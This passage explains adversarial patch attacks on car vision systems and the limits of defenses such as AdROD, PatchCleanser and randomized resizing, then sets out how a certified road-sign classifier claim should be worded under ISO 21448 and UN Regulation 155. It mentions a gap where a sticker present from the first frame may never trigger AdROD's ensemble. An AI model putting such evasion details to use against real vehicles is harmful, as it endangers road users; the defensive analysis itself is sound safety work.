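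This fits well with a car's memory, because a hiding attack has to beat newly generated detectors in every frame. But the detectors share most of their weights, so a patch that fools one may fool many. Wu and colleagues report that AdROD outperformed five other defenses in tests that included printed patches and a driving simulator, but it has no proof of robustness. They also limit it to attacks on real objects, so it isn't designed to reject a false sign.

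Running an ensemble of ten detectors all the time reduced the speed on an embedded computer from 66.9 to 5.4 frames per second. A car at 50 km/h would get a result every 2.6 m, which may be enough for signs but is slow for pedestrians. AdROD therefore has a faster mode that starts the ensemble only when a tracked object suddenly disappears. A sticker that hides the sign from the first frame might never start the ensemble, because the sign would never have been tracked.

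Simple defenses can also reduce error at one distance while increasing it at another. When Chen and colleagues randomly resized and padded OpenPilot's images, the average error under the strongest attack fell from 34.45 m to 5.04 m for vehicles within 20 m. For vehicles 60 to 80 m away, the error changed direction and grew from 8.49 m to about 21 m.

A map check is probably the most useful addition to a certified road-sign classifier, because it addresses missing signs and posters that cover a whole sign. PatchBlock and AdROD may stop many ordinary attacks, but their test scores don't guarantee protection.

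### The claim for one certified sign classifier

ISO 21448, a standard on the safety of driving functions, covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design isn't good enough, such as when a car misreads a dirty sign. It excludes cybersecurity threats, which UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to assess and manage. A sticker computed to fool the car fits the regulation better. ISO/PAS 8800 addresses the safety of AI in road vehicles more generally. Under any of these documents, a certificate is useful evidence only if the manufacturer can justify the patch bound.

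The results that Saxena and colleagues published for German signs can serve as an example. For the ResNet-50 with mask-aware training, a careful claim would be:

With PatchCleanser at its recorded settings, this version of the classifier correctly labelled 93.7% of 2,000 unaltered test crops. For 60.0% of the crops, it provably returns the correct label however an attacker changes the pixels inside one upright square covering up to 2.4% of the crop. The proof applies only if the detector finds the sign, the attack does not move or resize the crop, and every pixel outside the square keeps its original value after blur, resizing and compression. It does not cover additional patches outside the square, larger patches, whole-sign posters, projected light, or missing or false signs.

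If a 60 cm sign exactly fills the crop, the square is about 9 cm wide. The claim should also include this width, calculated for the smallest sign on the route.

The 60.0% figure has a sampling error of about 2 points if the 2,000 crops are independent. It applies to real roads only if the signs there resemble the test crops in type, distance, weather and wear. The claim should also give a figure for each type of sign, especially speed limits. Readers can't tell from the claim which signs on a route have a guarantee, and it sets no limit on how long a reading takes.

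The manufacturer must also show that the car runs the software the evaluator certified. Retraining the network, compressing it to fit a smaller processor or changing how the car resizes a crop can alter some of the 666 masked predictions per sign. After any such change, the evaluator has to run the certification again, and the new percentage may be lower.
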